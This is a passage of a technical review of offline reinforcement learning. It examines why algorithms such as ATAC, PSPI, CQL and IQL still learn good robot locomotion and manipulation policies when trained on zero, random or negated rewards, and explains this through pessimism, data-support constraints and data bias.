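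The 30 datasets came from D4RL's three locomotion robots and from 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Counting the runs that selected settings and a separate safety test, the project trained about 16,000 policies. Each D4RL figure below averages ten seeds, with the final policy of each seed running for 50 episodes. On Hopper's medium data, the normalised scores were:

| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
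|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Decision transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

The recorded episodes score 44.3 on average, and behaviour cloning scores 53.3. All five algorithms score higher than both when trained on the negated reward, so imitation alone can't fully explain their performance. ATAC's score of 91.5 corresponds to a return of about 2,958 on the original reward, so its policy collected about −2,958 on the negated reward it was trained on.

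The project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, by Li, Misra and colleagues, shows videos of ATAC's policies on this dataset. The recorded behaviour policy falls over, but the learned policies stay up. Li and colleagues see no qualitative difference between the policies trained on different rewards.

The scores leave open whether the negated reward had any effect at all. Episode lengths, which the paper also reports, help to answer this. Hopper's torque cost is negligible, so its reward formula gives

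$$\text{average forward speed} \approx \frac{\text{return}}{\text{steps}} - 1$$

With the true reward, ATAC's policy stays up for 808 steps on average, at a speed of 2.39. With the negated reward it lasts 998 steps at 1.96. It scores higher because it falls less, although it moves more slowly. The same calculation for ATAC on all five Hopper datasets gives these average speeds:

| Hopper data | Recorded | True reward | Zero | Negated |
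|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | −0.15 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| medium-replay | 1.38 | 2.28 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| medium | 2.11 | 2.39 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| medium-expert | 2.36 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 1.93 |
| expert | 2.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.59 |

On the expert data, the sign of the reward makes no difference. On the medium data, it makes little difference compared with having no reward. The medium-expert data contains a slow gait and a fast one, and the policy trained on it hops at close to the expert's speed with the zero reward but slightly slower than the medium policy with the negated reward. The normalised scores partly hide this difference in speed, because the slow policy almost never falls and so still scores 90.4.

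The results on the random data are different. The negated reward raises ATAC's score from 5.6 to 30.5, but the robot's average speed is 0.01, so it has only learned to balance on the spot. The zero-reward policy also stays in place, and it falls sooner.

### HalfCheetah, where no episode ends early

HalfCheetah is the clearest case because a policy can't escape a penalty by falling or raise its score by staying up longer. Standing still scores 2.3, so a score well above that means the policy is running forward.

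| Algorithm | Medium: true | Zero | Negated | Medium-expert: true | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| PSPI | 49.4 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 86.7 | 52.6 | 42.2 |
| IQL | 50.0 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 94.8 | 56.5 | 37.9 |
| CQL | 57.2 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 42.4 |
| Decision transformer | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

On the medium data, behaviour cloning scores 42.2, and ATAC, PSPI and CQL score within a point of that when trained with the negated reward. ATAC's score of 41.4 corresponds to a return of about 4,860 under the true reward, so the policy incurs a penalty of nearly 5 per step when standing still would incur none. Training with the true reward lifts ATAC about nine points above cloning. Reversing the reward removes that gain but leaves the recorded gait. One half-trained policy produced the whole dataset, so it probably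 contains almost no slow running, standing or backward running that the algorithms could learn instead.

IQL slows down more, to 34.7. The recorded policy varied its torques from step to step, and IQL probably gave more weight to the less effective ones.

The medium-expert data contains an alternative, since half of it comes from the medium policy, which scores about 41, and half from the expert, which scores about 88. With the negated reward, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL all score between 37.9 and 42.4, so they run at about the speed of the slower recorded gait. This agrees with the single-decision calculation for a KL constraint. When two actions are equally common in the data, the logarithm of the odds between them is zero, so even a small penalty on one makes the policy favour the other.

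How much of the drop comes from the penalty depends on the algorithm. ATAC falls from 91.5 to 46.4 when the reward is set to zero, and reversing the reward lowers the score by only five more points. CQL scores 81.2 with no reward and 42.4 with the negated one, so the penalty accounts for nearly 39 points. PSPI and IQL lie between them.

Changing the reward hardly affects the decision transformer. With the negated reward, its target return comes from the slowest trajectories in the data, yet it still scores 78.3, above behaviour cloning's 67.9. The decision transformer does not use pessimism, so pessimism is not the only possible reason for a policy to be insensitive to its reward.

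The strongest case of a policy changing in line with the negated reward comes from HalfCheetah's random data. CQL scores −5.4 there, a return of about −951, or −0.95 per step. The robot has six joints with torques between −1 and 1, so the torque penalty can be at most 0.6 per step. The remaining 0.35 or more must come from moving backward. CQL scores 1.0 with the zero reward, so the negated reward caused the lower score. The random recordings cover a wide range of torques, and CQL could piece together backward movement from them.

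ATAC did not do this with the same data. It scored 2.2 with each of the four rewards, including the true one, and standing still earns about the same. The average of many random torques is close to zero, so a policy that stays near that average hardly moves.

### A score of 31 for standing still

Hopper's medium-replay data comes from many policies, and wrong rewards clearly lower the score there. PSPI scores 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one. Even with the negated reward, the robot never falls and lasts all 1,000 steps in every episode. Behaviour cloning scores only 26.7, so someone looking only at the scores could count 31.0 as another good policy learned from a bad reward.

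Converting the score back into a return gives

$$31.0 \times 32.5457 - 20.27 \approx 989$$

That is just under the 1,000 the robot would get from alive bonuses alone, so its average speed is about −0.01 and it is standing still.

Standing still is a partial response to the negated reward. The policy avoids the penalty on forward speed but still receives the full penalty for staying upright. If the reward had penalised only forward speed, standing still would have incurred no penalty, and only moving backward would have scored higher.

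With the zero reward, PSPI scores 32.4, also over 1,000 steps, which works out at a speed of 0.03. Removing the reward was enough to stop the robot from hopping forward, so its stopping under the penalty can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The random reward gives a speed of 0.51, with much more variation between seeds.

The penalty appears to have a larger effect on ATAC on this dataset. ATAC hops at 1.34 with the zero reward and at 0.70 with the negated one. However, the two runs used different settings, with the negated run more tightly constrained, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

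Li and colleagues conclude from the replay datasets that varied data needs a better reward, because it contains several ways to keep going, many of them poor. Without a good reward, a large and diverse dataset can therefore hurt performance.

### Robot arms that should prefer not to finish

The other 15 datasets come from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm opens doors, presses buttons or puts a peg into a hole. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded ten trajectories from the benchmark's scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added to its actions. They rescaled the true reward to lie between −1 and 0 and ended each episode when the arm reached its goal. Failed attempts ran to the limit of 500 steps.

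Under the negated reward, every step earns between 0 and 1, and success ends the episode. A policy that maximised this reward would delay success as long as possible or avoid it entirely. Yet ATAC trained on this reward reached the goal more often than behaviour cloning in nine of the 15 tasks. In peg insertion, its success rate was 92%, compared with 82% under the true reward and 58% for cloning. In the reaching task, it was 81%, compared with 86% under the true reward and 59% for cloning.

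Results elsewhere were mixed. Negating the reward lowered ATAC's success rate from 100% to 62% on a door-locking task, IQL's from 60% to 11% on peg insertion, and CQL's from 82% to zero on door opening. Even with the true reward, ATAC did worse than behaviour cloning on some tasks.

Li and colleagues changed the Meta-World benchmark so that an episode ends when the goal is reached. In the original, every trajectory lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and they say that such data would not generally favour success. With the change, only successful recordings have a marked end, and failed ones stop without one. They attribute the good results to pessimism about what would have followed the failed recordings.

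### Choosing settings by the true score

Li and colleagues chose settings separately for each dataset and reward. For D4RL, they tried up to four combinations with two seeds each, kept the one with the highest score and then trained ten new seeds with it. They always computed the score from the true reward, even when they trained on the negated reward. Using new seeds guards against choosing a combination that scored well only because of lucky seeds and then reporting that score, but the selection still favours settings under which the policy ignores its training reward.

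The selected β values support this. ATAC's smallest and most pessimistic β, 0.1, was selected on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets with the negated reward and on four with the true reward. The scores compared on Hopper's medium data, 84.8 and 91.5, came from runs with β = 10 and β = 1 respectively.

Someone who wanted a robot to run backward would have judged the settings by the negated reward and might have chosen less pessimistic ones. The experiments therefore show that a sufficiently pessimistic setting preserves the recorded behaviour under a penalty, but they are weaker evidence about how an algorithm behaves at its usual settings.

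CQL offers a rough check because both groups ran it with the zero reward on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data. Shin and colleagues, who report using the values suggested by CQL's developers, got a return of −512. Li and colleagues, who chose the best of four values, got a score of 34.2, equivalent to a return of about 3,966. Their code and seeds also differed, so the selection may not explain all of this very large gap.

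This bias favours the recorded behaviour, so the contrary results are more convincing. Even with settings picked for the highest true score, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL all fell to about the score of the slower gait on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data.

Selection with two seeds was also noisy. PSPI trained with random rewards on Hopper's medium-expert data averaged 101.1 during selection but 58.8 on the ten new seeds.

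### Taking the falls out of the data

For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the terminal transitions, which record falls, from the data before training with a wrong reward. They explain that a policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling. Removing only the end-of-episode mark would have left an invalid transition, because D4RL stores only a placeholder for the next state after a fall.

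The deletion matters a great deal when the reward is negated, because it removes falling, one of the two good responses. On the medium data, hopping on forever at a penalty of about 3 per step has a discounted total of about −300, while a fall ends the penalties within a few steps. The original recordings contain many falls, but no step in the edited ones shows that a fall ends the penalties, so the edited data give no basis for preferring a fall to hopping on.

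To check what the deletion does by itself, Li and colleagues also trained with the true reward on the edited data:

| Hopper data and algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | Negated reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 91.5 |
| medium, PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 63.0 |
| medium, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 89.0 |
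| medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 48.1 |
| medium-replay, PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 31.0 |
| random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 30.5 |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison because their data differ only in the reward. On the medium data, all four algorithms still do at least as well with the negated reward as with the true one, so the deletion doesn't explain the main result. On the random data, the deletion accounts for about half of ATAC's apparent gain from the negated reward.

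The control leaves out the fourth combination, a negated reward with the falls kept. That run would test whether the hopper keeps hopping when its recordings show a way to end the penalty. Given a difference of roughly 300 in value, it might well learn to fall. Shin and colleagues' experiments don't answer this question because they used only zero and average rewards. The Hopper result therefore shows only that the robot keeps hopping when the recordings no longer show falling as a way to end the penalty. HalfCheetah has no terminal transitions, so its results don't depend on whether falls are kept.

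### When CQL and IQL fail

CQL and IQL often do badly with wrong rewards, particularly on Walker2d. On its medium data, CQL scores 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. ATAC still scores 76.6 with zero reward, which at first sight suggests that CQL responds more to its reward than ATAC does.

With the true reward and the falls deleted, CQL scores only 2.1, so the deletion alone is enough to ruin the policy. The same happens on Hopper's expert data, where CQL scores 101.2 with the original recordings, 0.6 with the true reward but without the falls, and 0.7 with the zero reward. IQL also drops, from 110.3 to 24.3. Li and colleagues suspect that value learning becomes unstable when no transition marks the end of an episode. They also gave CQL ATAC's network design, which made no consistent difference.

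In this condition, the algorithms often score higher with the negated reward than with the true one. On Hopper's expert data without falls, CQL scores 66.0 with the negated reward and 0.6 with the true one, while IQL scores 48.5 and 24.3. If these algorithms were failing because they followed their reward, they would score higher with the true one.

Hopper's random data may be an exception. With the negated reward, CQL's policy falls after six steps in every seed, and its return implies that it moves backward. A policy that followed the negated reward could behave this way. But CQL's policy also falls within 17 steps on average when trained on the same edited data with the true reward, so a quick fall on Hopper is weak evidence that the policy followed the negated reward. CQL's backward run on HalfCheetah is much stronger evidence, because HalfCheetah's recordings contained no falls to delete.

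## 2023: the explanation from pessimism and biased data

On Hopper's medium data, the recorded episodes last 457 steps on average, and a cloned policy stays up for 541. ATAC, trained on the same data with every reward set to zero, stays up for almost exactly 1,000. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm and bias in the data. Pessimism gives the learned policy an incentive to stay within the data support over the long term, which they call the survival instinct. The data often contain few ways to stay within that support for long, and those few tend to be good at the task.

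The survival instinct is a tendency to stay within the recorded data, which does not necessarily mean staying upright. If the recordings include falls that end the episode, an algorithm with this tendency may well learn to fall.

### The implicit constraint

Let μ(*s*, *a*) now be the probability of a state-action pair in the data, *r* the true reward, and *r̃* the reward written in the recordings, which may be wrong. Define a cost that is 1 outside the data support and 0 inside it:

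$$c_\mu(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu(s,a) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, although its code contains no such constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c_\mu} \le 0$$

Here each V is the expected discounted total, over an episode, of the reward or cost in its subscript. The cost is never negative, so the constraint is satisfied only if the total cost is zero, which means the policy never leaves the support. A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

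The recorded reward now ranks only the policies that stay within the data. If only one gait can continue indefinitely without leaving the data, reversing the reward does not change the solution.

To stay within the data, a policy must account for where its actions lead. Even if it takes a recorded action at every step, it can reach a state where the recordings stop, for example because an operator switched the robot off there. Avoiding that state may require a different action many steps earlier. Behaviour cloning doesn't account for these later consequences.

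The constraint depends only on whether an action occurs in the data, not on how often. In the earlier one-step example, a KL penalty kept the policy hopping because standing was rare in the data. Under the constraint, the policy always stands, because standing is inside the support and incurs no penalty. The theory explains why a penalty fails when the alternative is missing from the data, but not why it fails when the alternative is rare.

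In the proof for ATAC, the pull towards common actions disappears as the dataset grows. This is because β is proportional to the two-thirds power of the number of recorded transitions, and when β is large, a very small penalty is enough to favour a rare action. Most of the ATAC runs with a negated reward used the smallest β available, 0.1, so the rarity of the alternatives may also have protected the recorded behaviour in those runs.

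### Why pessimism produces the constraint

Consider every reward *r̄* that agrees with *r̃* on the recorded state-action pairs but can take any value between −*R* and 1 elsewhere. The dataset is the same under all of them, so a learner can't tell which one is real. Li and colleagues call an algorithm *R*-admissible if, with high probability, its learned policy π̂ satisfies

$$\max_{\bar r}\left(V^{\pi}_{\bar r} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\bar r}\right) \le \mathcal{E}(\pi,\mu) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

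where the error on the right vanishes with growing data if the data cover π. In other words, π̂ does nearly as well as any covered policy under all of these rewards at once.

With unlimited data, an algorithm that maximises the worst-case return has this property. A covered policy π visits only states and actions in the data, so it earns the same return under every *r̄*. The learned policy has the best worst-case return, so it earns at least as much as π under every *r̄*. Ordinary Q-learning has no such guarantee, because it may choose an unrecorded action whose value it has overestimated, and some *r̄* gives that action a reward of −*R*.

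One of the possible rewards is *r̃* − λ*c*<sub>μ</sub>, which charges λ for every step outside the data and belongs to the set if λ is at most *R* − 1. Let π† be the solution of the constrained problem. It never leaves the data and never pays the charge, so admissibility gives

$$V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde r} + \lambda\, V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu} \le \mathcal{E}$$

The last term on the left can't be negative, so π̂ collects nearly as much recorded reward as π†. The recorded reward lies between −1 and 1, so the two returns differ by at most 2/(1 − γ). It follows that

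$$V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathcal{E} + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

When γ = 0.99 and the error is negligible, the right-hand side is 200/λ. The learned policy can depart less when the possible rewards can penalise a departure more heavily.

Li and colleagues' proof is tighter than this shortened one. It uses a sensitivity function κ(δ), the maximum recorded reward a policy could gain by violating the constraint by up to δ. If κ(δ) shrinks to zero along with δ, an algorithm that is pessimistic enough violates the constraint by at most δ + κ(δ), plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows.

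They prove admissibility for nine algorithms, in problems with finitely many states and actions:

| Form of pessimism | Learns values directly | Learns a model of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst value function or model that fits the data | ATAC, PSPI | ARMOR, CPPO |
| Subtracts a penalty where data are scarce | VI-LCB | MOPO |
| Excludes actions with too little data | PPI, PQI | MOReL |

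CQL, IQL and the decision transformer are not on the list. CQL and IQL may or may not have a survival instinct, since a missing proof does not show that they lack one. Of the nine algorithms on the list, Li and colleagues ran only ATAC and PSPI on the simulated robots.

### Hopping forever or falling once

Suppose that the recorded reward for a hopper is −1 per step and that γ = 0.99. Hopping forever then has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the hopper falls after 20 steps, its discounted return up to that point is −18.2, and the total value depends on the value the algorithm assigns to what follows the fall.

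In the ATAC and PSPI runs, the lowest value that the code allowed as a learning target was

$$V_{\min} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min(-1,\ \tilde r_{\min})$$

where *r̃*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest recorded reward. In this example it comes to −200. If pessimism pushes the value of the unknown down to this limit, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Cost of the steps taken | Discounted value of what follows | Total |
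|---|---|---|---|
| Hop forever | −100 | none | −100 |
| Fall, with the ending recorded | −18.2 | 0 | −18.2 |
| Fall, with the ending deleted and the unknown valued at −200 | −18.2 | −163.6 | −181.8 |
| Fall, with the ending deleted and the unknown valued at 0 | −18.2 | 0 | −18.2 |

If the data mark a fall as the end of the episode, falling scores better than hopping forever, however late the fall comes, because a finite run of penalties always totals less than the 100 that endless hopping would incur. Hopping scores better if the data leave out that ending and the algorithm assigns a value below −100 to outcomes the data don't cover.

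Marking a transition as terminal acts like adding a state in which the robot can remain forever, so the data still cover a robot that has fallen. Li and colleagues deleted these transitions so that falling would take the robot outside the data, which pessimism discourages.

A harsher penalty doesn't help. At 10 per step, hopping forever is worth −1,000, but the lowest permitted value drops to −2,000, so the ranking stays the same. With a zero reward, hopping is worth 0, so it ranks above the unknown if the unknown has any negative value.

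### When staying inside the data suits the task

The survival instinct explains why the hopper stays in its data, but a good score also requires that the policies that stay there do well on the true task. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. For a set *R̃* of possible recorded rewards, they call a data distribution 1/ε-positively biased if

$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde R}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \left(V^{\pi^*}_{r} - V^{\pi}_{r}\right) \le \epsilon + O(\delta) \quad \text{for all } \delta \ge 0$$

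Here π\* is the best policy for the true reward, and Π†(δ) is the set of policies that solve the constrained problem to within δ in both reward and constraint. Apart from the δ term, ε is the largest loss in true return that training on a reward from the set could cause. If ε = 0, the data are infinitely positively biased.

The definition is very hard to satisfy when the set includes the negated reward. The solution to the constrained problem is then the policy that does worst on the true task among those that stay in the data. ε can be small only if that policy is nearly optimal, which means every other policy that stays in the data must be too. The condition is just as strict for a zero reward, because any of these policies is then a solution.

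HalfCheetah's medium-expert data fail this test because the slow gait can continue for as long as the fast one. When the reward is negated, the solution to the constrained problem is therefore the slow gait.

### Where the helpful bias comes from

In the simplest case, the data comes from a deterministic expert. Each recorded state then has just one action, so a policy can stay within the data only by copying the expert. This supports the conjecture by Shin and colleagues that imitation explains the results on expert data.

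Suppose instead that the expert is randomised and makes a disastrous move 1% of the time. Cloning repeats the move about 1% of the time, but because the move appears in the data, a wrong reward could lead a pessimistic algorithm to choose it whenever possible. Li and colleagues mention this kind of case as one where imitation can work well without positive data bias.

The definition of "support" is also awkward for D4RL, where the expert is a SAC policy that normally draws its torques at random around a preferred value. Bell-shaped noise gives every torque some probability, so strictly speaking the support includes every torque in the states the expert visited. The theory fits these data only if "support" means the region the recordings cover well.

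Another source is length bias, where the better trajectories are also the longer ones. It arises when someone stops a recording because it is going badly. On their project's web page, Li and colleagues give the example of an operator with limited time who resets a robot that is clearly making no progress. A shorter workshop version, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023), describes the resulting bias as human.

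Formally, for episodes of *H* steps, if every full-length recording earns a true return within *H*ε′ of the best possible, the data are 1/(*H*ε′)-positively biased for any recorded reward. Shorter recordings don't have to meet this condition, so the average recording can be poor.

Hopper's medium data come close to this. The robot's average speed in the recordings is 2.11, and by the reward formula, keeping that up for 1,000 steps would score 96. ATAC scores 94.0 with the zero reward. In the random data, the average speed is −0.15, which would score 27 over 1,000 steps, and ATAC's zero-reward policy scores 22.6. So length bias can raise a policy's score to what the recorded movement would score if it continued, which is nearly expert level for the medium data and little more than the score for standing up for the random data.

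HalfCheetah's data have no length bias, because its episodes never end early.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the bias by experiment. They train one algorithm with the zero, random and negated rewards, take the lowest of the three true returns, and divide the best achievable return by the difference between the two. A large result means that even the worst of the three rewards did little harm. On Walker2d's medium data, taking 100 as the best normalised score, ATAC's lowest score is 72.7, which gives an estimate of 3.7, while CQL's is 1.2, which gives 1.0. The estimate therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset, so a low value doesn't establish that the data are unhelpful.

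### Goals that last

In tasks with a goal, the way the recordings end can create helpful bias. In the robot-arm data, marking success as terminal in effect lets the arm stay at its goal forever, while failed recordings stop after 500 steps.

Li and colleagues used γ = 0.998 for these tasks, so the lowest permitted value was −1,000. Suppose that the negated reward pays the maximum of 1 for every step of failure:

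$$\frac{1 - 0.998^{500}}{1 - 0.998} + 0.998^{500} \times (-1000) \approx 316 - 368 = -52$$

Success is worth at least 0, because the steps before it earn no negative reward and nothing follows it. It is therefore worth more than failure, even though the reward function rewards failure. The margin is small, and without pessimism about what follows step 500, failure would be worth up to 316 more than success. The algorithm also has to carry this pessimism back through hundreds of steps, which may be one reason the robot-arm results were so mixed.

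The calculation assumes that a failed recording eventually ends. But if an arm hovers in one place, the data contain steps that lead from a state back to nearly the same state, so a policy could hover forever without leaving the data and collect up to 500 in total. A planner that includes the time in its description of the state prevents this, because hovering at step 499 is then a different state from hovering at step 10.

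### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small grid world. An agent moves from square to square, earning +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recordings are poor and don't cover every square. A recording stops if the agent touches lava, and otherwise runs until the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever.

Behaviour cloning fails on these data. Each of its moves appears in the recordings, but the moves can lead to places where the recordings stop. PEVI, the count-based algorithm, learns the same policy from the zero, random and negated rewards, and that policy reaches the key.

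To see how this can happen with the negated reward, which pays 1 for touching lava, suppose that an episode has 20 steps. PEVI starts by assigning the lowest possible return, −20, to anything it has no data about. Leaving aside its smaller penalties for squares with few visits, the options are:

- An agent that touches the lava at step 5 earns 1, but the recordings stop there. The total is 1 − 20 = −19.
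- An agent that wanders until the recordings time out earns 0 and then also runs out of data, so its total is −20.
- An agent that reaches the key at step 10 loses at most 1 on each of the 11 steps from then on. Its total is −11 or better.

The planner chooses the key although the reward penalises it, because the data continue to the end only there. In the second option, this bias arises only if the planner looks at least one step past the recorded time limit. Otherwise, a wandering recording lasts as long as one that reaches the key, and the bias disappears. Li and colleagues give two remedies for problems with fixed-length episodes: extending the planner's horizon by one step, or cutting the last step from every recording that doesn't reach the goal.

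### What the guarantee requires

From all this, Li and colleagues conclude that offline RL is "doubly robust". It can learn a nearly optimal policy if the reward is correct or if the data have a positive bias. Their main theorem states that

$$V^{\pi^*}_{r} - V^{\hat\pi}_{r} \le \epsilon + O(\iota), \qquad \iota = \delta + \kappa(\delta) + o(1)$$

where *o*(1) vanishes as the dataset grows.

The reward still counts as correct if it differs from the true reward by a shaping term, which changes the reward at each step without changing how policies rank. A further error of up to ε₁ per step on the recorded pairs lowers the return by at most 2ε₁/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 lowers the return by up to 2, when the best possible return is 100.

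The claim of double robustness also assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does. Hopper's medium data probably don't, since they came from a half-trained policy and the expert hops faster. Yet those data gave the most striking results with wrong rewards, probably because their best behaviour is already close to expert level, so little is lost by missing the rest. The formal guarantee still doesn't apply as it stands.

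The theorem assumes far more pessimism than the experiments used. It requires the algorithm to be *R*-admissible with *R* = *K*/δ + 2, where *K* is an upper bound on κ. In the worst case at γ = 0.99, *K* is 200, so δ = 0.01 requires an *R* of about 20,000, whereas a lowest permitted value of −200 corresponds to *R* = 2.

To see how −200 can be too mild, suppose that one recorded route gives a reward of 1 per step for 41 steps and then runs out of data, while the only way to stay inside the data gives −1 per step forever. The discounted total is −98.7 for the route that runs out and −100 for staying, so the algorithm leaves the data. The theorem's requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the runs could succeed without meeting it, and many did.

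For episodes of *H* steps, Li and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 2*H* + 1 for leaving the data is large enough. Their proof assumes that any policy that ever leaves the data does so at least once per episode on average, which holds only if there is no randomness. If a gamble gains nearly 2*H* and leads out of the data in 1% of runs, the penalty has to be about 100 times larger. Some finite penalty still works in any finite problem, so this changes the size of the penalty needed but not the main conclusion.

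The proof for ATAC also assumes that the data match the situations that the behaviour policy, or a mixture of such policies, would visit over complete runs. Recordings that someone cut short don't meet this condition. According to the workshop paper by Li and colleagues, behaviour cloning also has a survival instinct when the condition holds. The ATAC proof therefore doesn't cover the hopper runs in which ATAC outlasted cloning. PSPI's proof doesn't require the condition, and PSPI also outlasted cloning, lasting 898 steps on Hopper's medium data under the zero reward.

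Finally, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays in the data. For a robot with continuous torques, a neural network has to be trained gradually towards such a policy, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce one.

### Safe recordings and safe policies

The theory also predicts that if the data cover only safe states and some policy can stay inside them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. The prediction applies even if the behaviour policy is unsafe. For example, the medium hopper falls regularly, but its recordings contain no falls once the terminal transitions are removed.

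At γ = 0.99, the guarantee is weak for the later part of a long episode. It discounts departures from the data by how late they happen, so a policy that always left the data at step 500 would count as only a 0.7% violation of the constraint. The version for fixed-length episodes limits the undiscounted probability of ever leaving the data.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC kept its average cost within the limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialised safe-RL algorithm for each dataset, which had access to all the data, stayed within the limit on seven.

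So simple filtering performed about as well as specialised methods, but it did not reliably produce safe policies. On one task, in which a simulated car drives in circles, ATAC's cost was six times the limit, although its training data contained no costly step. Both algorithms exceeded the limit on all four circle datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets. Another possibility is that no policy can stay inside the filtered data, in which case the theory's guarantee does not apply. The experiments used three seeds each. They all used the true reward, so they don't test whether a policy stays safe under a wrong one.

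### Survival compared with imitation

If wrong-reward training were only a form of imitation, its policies should behave like cloned ones. The zero reward gives a clean comparison, because it contains no information of its own. These are the average episode lengths:

| Data | Recorded | Cloning | ATAC, zero reward | PSPI, zero reward | Decision transformer, zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
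| Hopper random | 22 | 93 | 714 | 354 | 240 |
| Hopper medium | 457 | 541 | 1,000 | 898 | 641 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 197 | 345 | 905 | 1,000 | 742 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 276 | 313 | 968 | 997 | 756 |

ATAC and PSPI stay upright far longer than the cloned policy in every row. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, PSPI also scores 69.9, against 19.3 for the cloned policy. Imitation doesn't explain gaps of this size.

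IQL acts much more like behaviour cloning. Its objective should reduce to cloning when every reward is zero, as AWR's does. On Hopper's medium data, IQL with the zero reward lasts 539 steps, and the cloned policy lasts 541. IQL never evaluates unrecorded actions, so it can't give them lower values, and under a zero reward nothing in it would favour staying in the data.

The decision transformer has no pessimism, yet it lasts more than twice as long as the cloned policy in three of the four rows. Unlike the cloned policy's input, its input includes the previous 20 steps, which in mixed data probably helps it to identify its current gait and continue with it. Outlasting a simple cloned policy therefore does not prove that an algorithm has a survival instinct. The case for ATAC and PSPI is stronger because the theory predicts their behaviour from their design, and they last even longer than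 the decision transformer.

HalfCheetah's medium-expert data also distinguish the two accounts. Reversing the reward makes little difference to the decision transformer, as expected of an imitator. The other four algorithms drop to the slow gait, as the constrained problem predicts. The medium data contain only one gait, so both accounts predict the same result there, and scores close to cloning don't show which is right.

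### When the bias runs against the user

Data bias can also be harmful. Li and colleagues warn that when it conflicts with what the user wants, running offline RL "even with the right reward would not lead to the right behavior". This is compatible with double robustness, by which a correct reward is enough, because double robustness assumes that the data cover the best policy. If the data lack the behaviour that the user wants, that assumption fails and a correct reward is no longer enough.

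Li and colleagues apply the warning to social bias, including bias by gender or race, which they say is hard to correct by relabelling the data with a different reward. For example, a lender's records might contain no approved loans for one group of applicants. Even if a new reward strongly favoured fair decisions, a pessimistic algorithm would assign a low value to approving such a loan because the data contain no examples of it. If the records contained a few approvals, the support constraint would no longer rule them out. A new reward could then work in principle, although it might have to be very large if the algorithm also penalises rare actions. They raise social bias as a risk but did not run an experiment on it.

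The same mechanism is useful when collecting bad examples would be harmful. A system might learn to avoid hateful speech without anyone having to collect examples of it, or learn to treat patients from records that include no deliberate harm. Whether the effect is helpful or harmful, the choice of what to record shapes behaviour in ways people usually expect the reward to. Li and colleagues therefore ask dataset publishers to document how they collected and cleaned their data, so that others can judge whether to train on it.

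## 2019 to 2026: changing the algorithm so that the reward counts for more

In the theory of Li and colleagues, the policy is not penalised for taking a recorded action, however rare the action is. Most practical algorithms do penalise rare actions. In the one-decision example with 99% hopping and 1% standing, a KL penalty with α = 1 kept the policy hopping 97.3% of the time, even though the reward penalised hopping by 1. From 2019 on, researchers found several ways to reduce the penalty on rare actions or to give the reward more weight against it. They mostly wanted higher scores on the true reward, so few of their experiments include a behaviour that the reward penalises. Readers often have to work out from a method's equations whether it would stop the hopping.

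### Allowing any action the data contain

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued that an algorithm should restrict which actions the policy takes but leave it free to choose how often. For a behaviour policy μ and a small threshold ε, their rule is

$$\pi(a|s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mu(a|s) \le \varepsilon$$

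With ε at 0.5%, the rule allows standing, because standing makes up 1% of the data. The policy that earns the most reward then always stands, as long as hopping carries any penalty. With ε at 5%, the rule forbids standing, so the policy always hops, regardless of the penalty. A support constraint can therefore completely prevent the penalty from being outweighed, as long as the alternative's share of the data is above the threshold. It can't help if the alternative never appears in the data.

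A very low threshold has its own risk, because the value of a rare action rests on few examples. Kumar and colleagues bound the loss from restricting the policy to a set Π:

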